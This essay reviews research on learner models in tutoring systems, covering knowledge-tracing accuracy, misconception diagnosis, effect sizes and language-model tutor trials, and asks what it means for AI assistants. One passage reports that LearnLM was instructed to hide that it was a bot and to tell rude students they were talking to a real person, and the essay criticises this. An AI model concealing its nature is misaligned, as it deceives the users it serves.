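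Hooshyar and colleagues also counted how often an estimate moved the wrong way, by falling after a right answer or rising after a wrong one. This happened in 50% of the untrained language model's updates, 45% of the fine-tuned model's and 41% of deep knowledge tracing's. The paper describes deep knowledge tracing's updates as stable and directionally correct, which is hard to reconcile with the 41% figure. In one sequence, a student answered three questions on multiplying and dividing integers correctly, and the fine-tuned model's estimate rose, dropped to 50% and then climbed back to 85%. A tutor that showed students these estimates would have trouble explaining many of the changes.

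Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, included the text of the questions. Students in their test data answered 66.5% of questions correctly, so a program that always predicted a right answer would match that figure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did no better. Qwen2.5-7B reached 64.6%, GPT-4o-mini 58.6% and Llama 1B 33.5%, partly because Llama often failed to reply in the required format. Three small specialised networks reached between 71.8% and 72.8%. Running them for 100,000 students with 40 predictions each would cost under $2 a year, compared with between about $1,200 and $25,000 for the language models. Fine-tuning raised Llama 1B to 71.0%, which suggests that the language models did poorly without it mainly because they had never learned from records of real students.

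Norris and colleagues got a much better result. Their three-billion-parameter model scored an AUC of 0.90 on the Eedi data, against 0.73 for deep knowledge tracing. Most of the advantage came from the text of the questions. When they replaced the questions with identification numbers, the score fell to 0.77. The model did equally well on questions from its training data and on ten withheld questions.

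The size of that lead depends partly on the model used for comparison. In Norris and colleagues' test, deep knowledge tracing predicted 63.2% of answers correctly on data where students were right 62.3% of the time, so it barely improved on always predicting a right answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' version beat the same kind of baseline by five percentage points. An AUC of 0.90 is high for this field, but that result comes from one data set, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues gained almost nothing by adding text to a specialised network.

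The weakest results come from Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, a data set of 1.7 million answers from 5,000 students that includes the questions and what the students actually wrote. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, all without fine-tuning. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly predicted whether a student would get a question right 56.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% for always predicting a right answer. It was correct for 68% of the questions that students got right and 43% of those they got wrong, so a tutor relying on it would overlook many struggling students. Giving the models 400 of a student's past answers instead of 50 made almost no difference to how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

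However, Worden and colleagues chose the questions in a way that made the task unusually hard. They divided each student's record into blocks of ten and took the first right and the first wrong answer from each block. A student who got nine out of ten right therefore contributed one right and one wrong answer, as did a student who got nine wrong. This removes much of the difference between strong and weak students, which knowledge tracing normally relies on. The best model's AUC of 0.56 is therefore not comparable with the 0.83 in Hooshyar and colleagues' study, and Worden and colleagues did not run a specialised model on the same sample.

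These experiments are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were small, cheap models even when they were new, and the open models have also fallen well behind. The experiments do show that a model that can solve mathematics problems can't necessarily predict which ones a particular student will get wrong. An assistant's developer would have to measure that separately.

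### Recovering what a student knows

A model can predict students' answers well and still misrepresent what they know. Beck and Chang (2007) argued in *Identifiability* that this is a basic problem for Bayesian knowledge tracing, because infinitely many sets of parameters give the same predictions about students' answers but different estimates of their knowledge.

Suppose a class is learning to add fractions, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. One explanation of its results is that 30% of the pupils already know the rule and the rest guess correctly 20% of the time. Another is that nobody knows the rule yet, but pupils guess correctly 41% of the time. Both explanations predict that 41% of first answers will be right:

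$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.41 = 0.41$$

Both predict 45.9% for the second question, and their predictions match for every later one. A teacher can't tell from a chart of the class's average progress whether almost a third of the pupils knew the rule at the start or none did.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, show that the problem Beck and Chang pointed out was not one of identifiability. The fractions example suggests why. The two explanations predict the same class average but different results for individual pupils, so records of individual pupils can distinguish them. If some pupils already know the rule, a pupil who gets the first question right probably belongs to that group, and has a 68% chance of getting the second one right. If nobody knows it,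 the first right answer was a lucky guess, and the chance is still 45.9%.

In practice, quite different parameters can still fit limited data almost equally well. Beck and Chang found that steering the search toward plausible values gave more believable estimates of how much students had learned, although predictive accuracy barely improved, with AUC rising from 0.614 to 0.620. Researchers still restrict the parameters for this reason, for example by capping the slip rate. Without a cap, the fitted parameters might imply that students who have learned a rule usually get it wrong.

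Scores on a separate test can be used to check a learner model's estimates more directly. In *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019) used data from 598 sixth-graders who had practised decimal numbers with a computer tutor and then taken a 43-question test. They compared each model's estimates with the test scores on four skills. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates lined up perfectly with the scores, and 0 that they had no linear relation. The final estimates from Bayesian knowledge tracing had correlations from 0.28 to 0.49.

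Scruggs and colleagues got better results by averaging a model's predictions over all the problems a student had attempted, instead of using only the last estimate. For deep knowledge tracing, the averages had correlations of 0.34 to 0.71. Averaging mattered more than using a deep network. On putting decimals in order, it raised the correlation for performance factors analysis from 0.28 to 0.69, almost level with the deep network's 0.71. One reason may be that most students have high estimates by the end of practice, so the last estimate no longer distinguishes those who learned easily from those who struggled. This is an argument for assistants keeping some record of how a user arrived at a view, as well as the latest guess about what the view is.

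Even the best of these results leaves much of the variation in test scores unexplained. With a correlation of 0.71, the estimates account for about half of it, and with a correlation of 0.28, about 8%. Some of the mismatch is due to the test, which had only four questions on completing a sequence of decimals, the skill with the lowest correlations. The ranking of models can also change with the measure. *Predicting Students' Future Success* notes that in later work by Scruggs and colleagues, the models that were best at predicting the next answer were not necessarily best at estimating ability on a later test.

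### Diagnosing a false belief

A student's wrong answers can help show whether a learner model can identify a misconception, which neither an AUC nor a correlation with test scores shows. One problem in Worden and colleagues' data asks how many batches of a spice mix a cook can make with 9 cups of chili powder if each batch needs 3/4 of a cup. The right answer is 12. A student who writes 27 has probably multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the denominator, while one who writes 1/12 has probably divided 3/4 by 9 instead of 9 by 3/4. A model that had identified either habit should be able to predict the corresponding answer.

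Worden and colleagues asked the language models to predict exactly what each student would enter. Overall, the models were right between 36% and 44% of the time, mostly because they often predicted the correct answer and students often gave it. When the student's answer was wrong, the models predicted it in only 3.7% to 13.5% of cases. Some of the students' errors must have been slips or random guesses that nobody could have predicted, so these figures understate how well the models detect real misconceptions. The figures still give little reason to trust a model's explanation of why a particular student makes mistakes.

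The models did somewhat better at predicting the most popular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The best model was right 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for random guessing, although GPT-OSS-120B did no better than chance. An assistant may therefore be able to predict that people often add denominators, but not whether a particular user does.

Teachers' knowledge of common errors seems useful. Worden and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues in which students made larger gains on a question if their teacher could predict its most common wrong answer. But a teacher can know which errors are common and still misread an individual, even with months of access to that person's work. In Brown and colleagues' account, a teacher missed a boy's carrying bug for much of a school year.

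A correct diagnosis may also stop being correct. Brown and VanLehn's repair theory gives a reason to expect this of arithmetic bugs. If a pupil who never learned to borrow improvises differently from one test to the next, the tutor will record two different bugs, although the pupil's knowledge has not changed. Similarly, a user with no settled view about why a program fails may blame a missing package because the error message suggests it, then offer another explanation a day later. An assistant that stores the first explanation as a belief overstates the user's conviction.

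### Acting on a diagnosis

Rare misconceptions are especially easy to overdiagnose. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's users hold a certain misconception. The assistant detects it in 80% of the users who hold it, and wrongly attributes it to 10% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 users, 100 hold the misconception, and the assistant flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the other 900. The share of flagged users who really hold the misconception is

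$$\frac{80}{80 + 90} \approx 47\%$$

so the assistant is wrong about more than half of the people it flags, despite error rates that look quite respectable. The result depends heavily on how common the misconception is. With the same error rates, a flag would be right 77% of the time if 30% of users held the misconception, but only 7% of the time if 1% did. A tutor for one school subject mostly looks for common errors in a fairly uniform group of students. An assistant serves people of all ages and occupations, and most of the specific false beliefs that it might look for are rare.

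A second piece of evidence makes the diagnosis much more reliable. Suppose the assistant asks each of the 170 flagged users a question that has the same error rates as the first check and makes its mistakes independently of it. The assistant would again flag 64 of the 80 who hold the misconception but only 9 of the 90 who don't, so 88% of the users flagged twice would hold it. However, 36 of the 100 people with the misconception would now go undetected. The question also has to provide new evidence, because a language model that rereads the same message would probably repeat its first mistake.

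How sure the assistant needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let $B$ be the benefit of correcting someone who holds the misconception, $C$ the cost of correcting someone who doesn't, and $p$ the probability that the diagnosis is right. A correction is worthwhile on average if

$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a needless correction does half as much harm as a needed one does good, the assistant should make the correction whenever $p$ is above one third, so 47% is enough. If a needless correction does twice as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is two thirds, so at 47% the assistant should find out more first.

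In the missing package example, the assistant can list what is installed in each Python environment. This takes a few seconds and helps to fix the program whatever the user believes, so it is worth doing even if the diagnosis is doubtful. Telling the user that they have misunderstood how environments work requires better evidence, because if the diagnosis is wrong, the correction wastes their time and may annoy them. Saving the misconception in a memory profile requires even better evidence, because a mistaken entry could affect every later conversation and the user may never see it.

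## How much do students gain, and does the learner model cause it?

Acting on a diagnosis is worthwhile only if the student learns more as a result. Researchers have made more than a hundred comparisons between students who used an intelligent tutoring system and students who learned some other way, and several teams have pooled the results in meta-analyses. These report effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On a test with an average of 60 marks and a standard deviation of 15, an effect size of 0.66 is a difference of about ten marks, which would move a student from the middle of the class to the 75th percentile.

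Nearly all of these studies tested complete systems. A tutoring system brings extra practice, immediate feedback, hints and new exercises into a classroom along with its learner model, so a gain on the final test doesn't show which of them produced it.

### Estimates of the total gain

For decades, researchers compared tutoring systems with a 1984 claim by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He reported that students with a personal human tutor scored two standard deviations above students in ordinary classes, enough to lift an average student to the 98th percentile. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, trace this figure to dissertations by two of Bloom's students. Both dissertations compared an ordinary class with two groups that used mastery learning, in which students must master one unit before they start the next. Mastery learning without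 tutors raised scores by 1.2 standard deviations, and adding trained undergraduate tutors raised them by another 0.8. Neither dissertation tested tutoring without mastery learning, so Bloom's figure combines the effects of both.

VanLehn's 2011 review estimated an effect on learning of 0.79 standard deviations for human tutors, 0.76 for systems that respond to each step of a student's work, and 0.31 for software that responds only to final answers. Many researchers had come to believe that the effects were about 2 for human tutors, 1 for intelligent tutoring systems, and 0.3 for simple teaching software. VanLehn rejected this ranking in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (2011).

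Later meta-analyses used different comparison groups and selected different studies. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) combined 107 results from 14,321 students, from elementary school to university. Kulik and Fletcher chose 50 evaluations from about 550 candidate reports. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) covered only school mathematics. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered 18 randomised experiments in US schools.

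| Review | Comparison group | Effect size of tutoring systems |
|---|---|---|
| VanLehn's 2011 review | No tutoring | 0.76 (step-by-step systems) |
| Ma and colleagues | No instruction | 1.23 |
| | Other teaching software | 0.57 |
| | Teacher-led large groups | 0.44 |
| | Textbook or workbook alone | 0.36 |
| | Small groups with a teacher | 0.05 |
| | One-to-one human tutor | −0.11 |
| Kulik and Fletcher | Conventional teaching | 0.66 (median) |
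| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper | Regular mathematics classes | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Leite and colleagues | Control groups in US schools | 0.27 |

The measured gain depends heavily on the comparison group. In Ma and colleagues' data, students using tutoring systems did far better than students who had no instruction and slightly worse than students who had a human tutor. Leite and colleagues point out that the "no tutoring" students in VanLehn's review mostly read a text on their own and solved problems without feedback. A tutoring system can be better than this kind of self-study without being any better than a good lesson.

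The evidence that tutoring systems match human tutors is also weaker than the averages of 0.76 and 0.79 suggest, because they come largely from separate studies. Ma and colleagues found only five studies that compared a system directly with individual human tutoring, with 404 students in total. The result is compatible with human tutors being anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations better to 0.10 worse. Kulik and Fletcher go further than VanLehn, concluding that tutoring systems outperform human tutors, whose typical effect they put at 0.40, but they also compare separate sets of studies, with different students and tests. The few direct comparisons do not show such an advantage.

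### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests used. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.73 in studies that used locally developed tests, usually written for the evaluation or the course, and 0.13 in studies that used standardised tests. The gap also appears within single studies, where the same students used the same tutor. An early version of Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used intelligent tutoring system, had an effect of 0.99 on local problem-solving tests and 0.36 on standardised multiple-choice tests. In a later evaluation with seventh-graders, the effects were 0.71 and 0.18.

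One explanation is that people who develop a tutor write tests that favour it. Another is that a standardised test covers many things the tutor never taught. Suppose a test has five equally long parts, and a fraction tutor raises scores on one of them by 0.7 standard deviations while leaving the other four unchanged. If scores on any two parts have a correlation of 0.5, the effect on the total score is only

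$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{5 + 20 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.18$$

The calculation divides the gain on one part of the test by the standard deviation of the total score. The pupils in this example did learn to add fractions, but the broad test makes their gain look small.

An assistant's developers would need to decide which kind of result they care about. To find out whether a user still thinks the Python package is missing, they should ask the user, which amounts to a local test. The correction would barely change the user's score on a general computing exam, but that exam would be the better measure if the developers wanted to claim that their assistant makes people more competent with computers.

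Ma and colleagues found no such gap, with effects of 0.41 on researchers' own tests and 0.42 on standardised ones. These averages limit the influence of the largest studies. A method that weights large studies much more heavily gave 0.40 and 0.27, so the large studies with standardised tests had probably found smaller gains. Leite and colleagues estimated effects of 0.48 on researchers' tests and 0.20 on standardised ones, but the first estimate has a very wide confidence interval, from −0.15 to 1.12.

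The most pessimistic review, by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, is much closer to one of the most optimistic, by Kulik and Fletcher, when the subject and type of test are the same. Kulik and Fletcher criticise Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper for including software not usually considered an intelligent tutoring system, and studies whose groups differed considerably before the teaching began. Yet among Kulik and Fletcher's own studies of school mathematics, the eight that used only standardised tests had an average effect of 0.10, close to Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's 0.01 to 0.09. The seven that used only local tests averaged 0.72.

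Effects also tend to be smaller in longer studies. Leite and colleagues report 0.45 for programmes of two weeks to three months and 0.11 for those longer than six months, though neither estimate is statistically significant. The effect was 0.46 on tests taken immediately after the programme and 0.16 on tests at the end of the school year. Novelty may wear off, and students may forget. Long studies also tend to use broader tests, which may explain part of the apparent decline. Ma and colleagues, however, found no decline with length. Leite and colleagues' overall figure also depends heavily on a single reading tutor, which accounts for 39 of their 77 effect sizes.

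How a school uses the software also matters. In one of the largest trials, summarised by Kulik and Fletcher, Pane and colleagues tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I with nearly 10,000 algebra students in the first year and another 10,000 in the second. In the first year, when teachers were new to the program, the effect size was −0.06, which was not statistically significant. In the second year it was 0.20, enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile.

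A much smaller study suggests what experienced teachers do differently. A teacher who knew a geometry tutor well got an effect of 0.96 with it, while two teachers who were new to such software got −0.23. The newcomers graded papers while their students were at the computers. The experienced teacher walked around, helped students who were stuck and gave extra questions to those who were not. In another study, technical faults made a programming tutor take up to a minute to respond, and its effect was 0.01. The next day, when the tutor worked properly, its effect was 0.31. A better learner model would not have changed what the new teachers did during class or made the faulty tutor respond faster.

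Kulik and Fletcher excluded results from badly implemented systems, so their median of 0.66 is best read as what a well-run system can add on a test that matches its lessons. The 0.20 in Leite and colleagues' review is a more realistic guide to what a US school could expect on a standardised test.

### Tutors built on language models

All of these meta-analyses cover systems from before the spread of chatbots. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a language-model tutor. The trial tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching, on the mathematics platform Eedi. It ran for seven weeks, from May to June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 from five UK secondary schools.

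Eedi asks multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones, and its designers have linked each wrong answer to a common misconception. Of the students who got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 received a short written hint about the misconception behind their answer. The other 74 entered a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisors read every message LearnLM drafted and could change or replace it before the student saw it. They sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later review of the drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

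| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the answer on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Chatting with a tutor helped students most on the question they had just discussed, where human tutors beat the written hint by about 26 percentage points. On the next unit, which built on the previous one but covered a new topic, human tutors' advantage over the hint was under five points, and LearnLM's was ten. Gains shrink as the test gets further from what the tutor taught, as they do between local and standardised tests.

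LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next unit is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, and McKee and colleagues estimate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. The same students alternated between the two kinds of tutor, so the trial could not measure the effect of months with either. Because a qualified teacher approved every message, the results describe a teacher working with an AI system. Supervisors most often edited drafts to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after students had lost patience.

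For every conversation, the platform gave LearnLM a small learner model. LearnLM's instructions contained the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. They also included the student's year group and a predicted quiz score, which determined how simple the explanations should be. If the prediction was below 50%, for example, the instructions called for brief, simple language.

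Under the same instructions, LearnLM was not to let students know it was a bot or use the word "AI". One sample reply for rude students reminded them that they were speaking to a real person. This was partly true, since a teacher was checking each message, and students had learned before the trial that their tutors might use AI support. Hiding the difference between the two kinds of chat makes the comparison fairer, because students' attitudes to AI can't influence the result. But the screen looked the same in both, which would have achieved most of that without instructing the model to conceal what it was. The results also may not apply to assistants that people know are machines, since people may trust or question them differently.

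Other trials have had mixed results. McKee and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues in which an AI tutor outperformed in-class active learning. That is a demanding comparison because students there solve problems instead of only listening. McKee and colleagues also cite research in which students with access to generative AI without teaching safeguards learned less.

### What the learner model adds

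The trial on Eedi cannot show how much the diagnosis helped, because the written hints used it too. Students in both groups got help that matched the misconception behind their answer. The groups differed in whether students could talk to someone about it. To isolate the learner model's effect, researchers need to compare two versions of the same tutor that differ only in whether they use the model.

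Such comparisons exist for many features of tutoring systems. An earlier review by Kulik and Fletcher (2012) included 21 "component evaluations", which typically compared the same system with and without a certain feature. These studies suit this question better than the much more common comparisons with classroom teaching.

The six reports that Kulik and Fletcher left out of their main 2016 analysis come close to this design. In most of them, the comparison group studied material from the tutor without interacting with it, either by reading a text containing the tutor's explanations or by watching recordings of somebody else's session. The median advantage of the full tutors was 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.66 in the studies with conventional teaching. In four physics experiments with 290 students, the advantage over reading the text was only 0.14. In a study of a tutor for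 database design, students who used the full version scored 0.36 standard deviations lower than those who used a cut-down one.

These results suggest that good explanations account for much of what tutoring systems achieve, even when they are not adapted to the student. The results do not measure the learner model's effect precisely, because removing all interaction also removes practice and feedback. The model's own contribution in these studies could therefore be smaller than 0.24. It could also be larger in other systems, since all six reports tested tutors that hold detailed conversations about a student's reasoning, and several used a single 37-minute session, which gives a learner model little time to become useful.

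Another approach is to compare systems that respond at different levels of detail. Suppose a student is adding 1/2 and 1/3. An answer-based tutor marks only the final answer. A step-based tutor also responds when the student converts 1/2 to 3/6. A substep-based tutor asks why the student chose sixths. In an example from VanLehn (2012), the tutor asks about the reasoning behind an equation the student has entered. A tutor that responds in more detail needs more information about the student's thinking.

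VanLehn's 2011 review found an effect of 0.31 for answer-based systems, 0.76 for step-based systems, 0.40 for substep-based systems and 0.79 for human tutors, who can respond to anything. VanLehn called the lack of further improvement beyond step-based systems the interaction plateau. Kulik and Fletcher dispute part of this, attributing the low figure for substep-based systems to the demanding comparison groups in those studies, such as students who read the tutor's own explanations. Among studies that used conventional teaching as the comparison, they found effects of 0.60 for step-based systems and 0.63 for substep-based ones. In both analyses, asking about the reasoning behind each step added little or nothing, on average, to responding to the step.

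A tutor can respond to a step without a lasting record of the student. It has to work out whether the step is right and what a better one would be, and an assistant can do the same with the code and error message it is given. If the plateau also holds for assistants, most of the benefit would come from reading the current conversation carefully, and a detailed memory profile would add less. This extrapolates from school and university courses, where students all work on similar problems. A stored profile could be more useful to an assistant whose user returns to the same unusual project every week.

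Ma and colleagues found an average effect of 0.40 both in the 58 studies where the tutor modelled misconceptions and in the 21 where it did not. This suggests that modelling misconceptions made no difference. But every system they analysed had some kind of learner model, because their definition of an intelligent tutoring system required one, so the comparison does not show whether having a learner model helps.

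The comparison is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Given the standard errors that Ma and colleagues report, the true difference could be about 0.17 in either direction. The two groups of studies also differ in other ways, including their subjects, students and tests, which can make the comparison misleading. In the same analysis, tutors that gave feedback had an average effect of 0.42, while tutors that gave none had 0.54, based on only ten studies. That gap is more likely to come from chance and other differences between the studies than from feedback making tutors worse. The equal figures for misconceptions could have the same explanations.

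Ma and colleagues argue that a detailed learner model lets a tutor choose better tasks and feedback, and that this may be why tutoring systems outperform other teaching software by 0.57. However, tutoring systems also often respond to individual steps, which ordinary software usually does not. The figures are also inconsistent. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ordinary teaching software beats classroom teaching by 0.31. Adding 0.57 would put tutoring systems about 0.88 ahead of classroom teaching, but their measured advantage is 0.44. The studies behind these figures must differ in ways unrelated to learner models.

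### Deciding when a student can move on

The learner model more plausibly contributes to gains in mastery learning, where the tutor uses it to decide when a student is ready for the next topic. Kulik and Fletcher cite a 1990 meta-analysis in which mastery learning raised scores by 0.57 standard deviations on local tests and 0.29 on standardised ones. Mastery learning also accounted for more than half of the famous gain in the two dissertations Bloom cited.

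Mastery learning helps because students need very different amounts of time. Fletcher and Kulik cite a 2001 study by Corbett in which the slowest undergraduates took about seven times as long as the fastest to learn parts of Lisp. If the fastest student needs 10 minutes to learn a rule and the slowest needs 70, a 30-minute lesson wastes 20 minutes of the first student's time and ends before the second is halfway through. In one evaluation of the ACT Programming Tutor, which set practice by knowledge tracing, 30 students who used it for an average of 12 hours scored one standard deviation higher than 10 students who did not. The tutor also responded to each step, so this result doesn't show how much of the difference came from knowledge tracing, and the comparison group was very small.

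A crude learner model may be enough for this purpose. A teacher can run a mastery course knowing only whether each student passed a short test at the end of each unit. Knowledge tracing can save students unnecessary exercises or catch gaps that a short test misses, but both methods work mainly by giving slower students more practice. To measure what the model adds, researchers would have to give a comparison group the same total practice but distribute it without the model.

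The best-supported use of learner models has little relevance to most assistants, because their users bring their own tasks and often want a solution rather than a lesson. The exception is when a user has asked to be taught.

### Diagnoses that change the remedy

In 1990 John Self, a researcher on learner modelling, advised designers not to diagnose what their system cannot treat. VanLehn makes a similar point with an example of five algebra errors, all of which instructors would handle by reteaching the same method. A diagnosis helps a student only if it leads the tutor to do something that works better than what the tutor would have done anyway.

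The argument can be put in a formula. Let $P(m)$ be the share of pupils whose error has cause $m$, and let $S(a, m)$ be the chance that remedy $a$ works for such a pupil. The most that a perfect diagnosis can add is

$$V = \sum_m P(m)\,\max_a S(a,m) \;-\; \max_a \sum_m P(m)\,S(a,m)$$

The first term is the success rate when every pupil gets the best remedy for their own error. The second is the success rate when all pupils get the single remedy that works best overall. If one remedy is best for everybody, the two terms are equal and diagnosis does not raise the success rate.

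Suppose that 60% of the pupils who add denominators believe this is the correct method, and 40% were careless or had no method in mind. Reteaching the method works for half of either group. A remedy aimed at the belief, such as pointing out that 2/5 is smaller than 1/2, works for 70% of those who hold it and 20% of the rest. Giving everyone the same remedy succeeds half the time, whichever one the tutor picks. With a perfect diagnosis, the success rate is

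$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 62\%$$

so the diagnosis is worth 12 percentage points. If the tutor detects only 80% of the pupils who hold the belief and wrongly attributes it to 10% of the others, the success rate falls to about 58%. If the special remedy works for only half of those who hold the belief, even a perfect diagnosis adds nothing.

This last case is the main reply to Self. A trial may find no benefit from modelling misconceptions because the remedies were weak, although the diagnoses were correct and would have been valuable with better remedies. A trial may also be too small to detect a benefit. Researchers would need roughly 550 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 58%, but the largest of the six reports that Kulik and Fletcher set aside had 342 students in total. Equal results for tutors with and without misconception models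 are weak evidence that such models are useless, but they give a designer no reason to expect large gains.

For some of an assistant's users, the right remedy clearly depends on the diagnosis. Reinstalling a package, for example, helps only if the package is missing. In such cases, it helps to find out what the user believes and whether it is true. In other cases, the best answer is the same whatever the user believes, and modeling those beliefs mainly adds a chance of being wrong about the person.

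Language models may make Self's advice less restrictive. Designers of older tutors had to write a remedy for each misconception by hand, while a language model can produce one for almost any mistake. Eedi could test whether these remedies work better than a clear general explanation by giving LearnLM the diagnosed misconception in half of its conversations, withholding it in the other half, and comparing how students do on the next unit.

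## When does adaptive feedback help or backfire?

After a tutor correctly diagnoses an error, it still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a pupil answers 5/18 to 4/9 + 1/9, and a fraction tutor correctly infers that the pupil added the denominators. The tutor could respond in at least six ways.

| Response | Example | What the tutor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the error | "That isn't right." | The correct answer |
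| Give a hint | "What size are the pieces you're adding?" | A useful next step |
| Ask | "How did you get 18?" | That the step needs discussion |
| Explain | "All the pieces are ninths, so add the tops and keep the 9." | The correct method |
| Refute the misconception | "You added the bottom numbers. That can't work, because 5/18 is smaller than 4/9." | The pupil's faulty rule |
| Wait | No message until the pupil finishes or asks | Whether the pupil will probably notice the error |

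Refutation depends most on the learner model. If the pupil was only careless, the tutor is arguing against a belief the pupil doesn't hold. Asking a question requires much less knowledge of the pupil, and the reply may show what the pupil was thinking.

### Giving and withholding help

Researchers who study tutoring systems call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. Help gets a student through the current problem faster and can stop them from practising a wrong method. But a student who is given the answer doesn't practise working it out, and may do worse later. If the system withholds help, a student who has no idea how to continue may guess or give up.

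VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their help to give the child just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the whole solution and asking the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

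The timing of help matters as well as the amount. In *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (2001), Corbett and Anderson compared several versions of the ACT Programming Tutor. One version pointed out each error immediately and made the student correct it at once. Another also flagged errors immediately but let students decide when to correct them. A third gave feedback only when the student asked for it. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026) cites this experiment among the evidence that adaptive instruction helps students learn.

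An assistant mostly gives feedback on demand, which works badly for correcting false beliefs because people ask about things they are unsure of. A user who is certain that a Python package is missing will ask how to reinstall it rather than whether it is already in another environment.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that measured both the immediate benefit of help and its later harm. The trial took place in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled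 a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

The groups differed only in how they practiced. Some classes used their textbooks and notes. Others could also use "GPT Base", a chat window running GPT-4 with the current problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. A third group used "GPT Tutor", which had the same model and chat window but much longer instructions, including one to give hints without revealing the full solution. The instructions also contained the correct solution, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to each one, all written by teachers.

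The table gives average scores out of 1. Each AI group's score is the textbook group's average plus the effect Bastani and colleagues estimated for that AI group.

| Practice method | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Compared with textbook practice, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged, so it avoided the harm but did not improve learning.

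Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly copied GPT Base's answers. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its arithmetic errors lowered students' practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students should have found the arithmetic easier to check. The wrong answers might themselves have harmed learning, but the reasoning errors did not detectably lower scores on the matching exam questions. A current model would get far more of these problems right, which would make copying more tempting.

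The teachers' notes in GPT Tutor worked like a small bug library. For a problem that asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the notes warned that a student might give the slope as 2 instead of 2/3. They told GPT-4 to point out that the slope can't be read directly from an equation in that form. GPT Tutor kept no lasting record of individual students, so the trial is evidence about preparing for common mistakes, not about modelling a particular person. The trial also can't show whether the notes or the withholding of answers prevented the harm, because GPT Base had neither safeguard.

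Students misjudged how the tools affected their learning, so user ratings would not have revealed the problem. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

A learner model could have made the same mistake if it had counted every correct practice answer as evidence of knowledge. It would have rated the GPT Base group above the textbook group, even though the GPT Base group did worse on the exam. Knowledge tracing partly avoids this error by counting a request for help as a wrong answer. An assistant should also be cautious about what it infers from a user's success. If a program runs after the assistant has fixed it, the user may still believe that the package was missing.

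### Students who exploit the help

Copying from GPT Base is a form of what tutoring researchers call gaming the system, getting right answers by exploiting the software's help and feedback instead of thinking about the problem. In an older tutor, a student might enter one number after another until the tutor accepted one. Another method is hint abuse, in which the student clicks quickly through the hints to reach the last one, which gives the answer. The developers of Cognitive Tutors responded by adding a delay before that last hint.

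A chatbot makes hint abuse easier, because the student can just ask for the answer. Bastani and colleagues found that this was the most common request to GPT Base. In the vast majority of conversations with GPT Base, the student at some point only repeated the question or asked for the answer. Students using GPT Tutor more often described their own attempts or asked for help with a step, and they sent more messages per problem as they got used to it.

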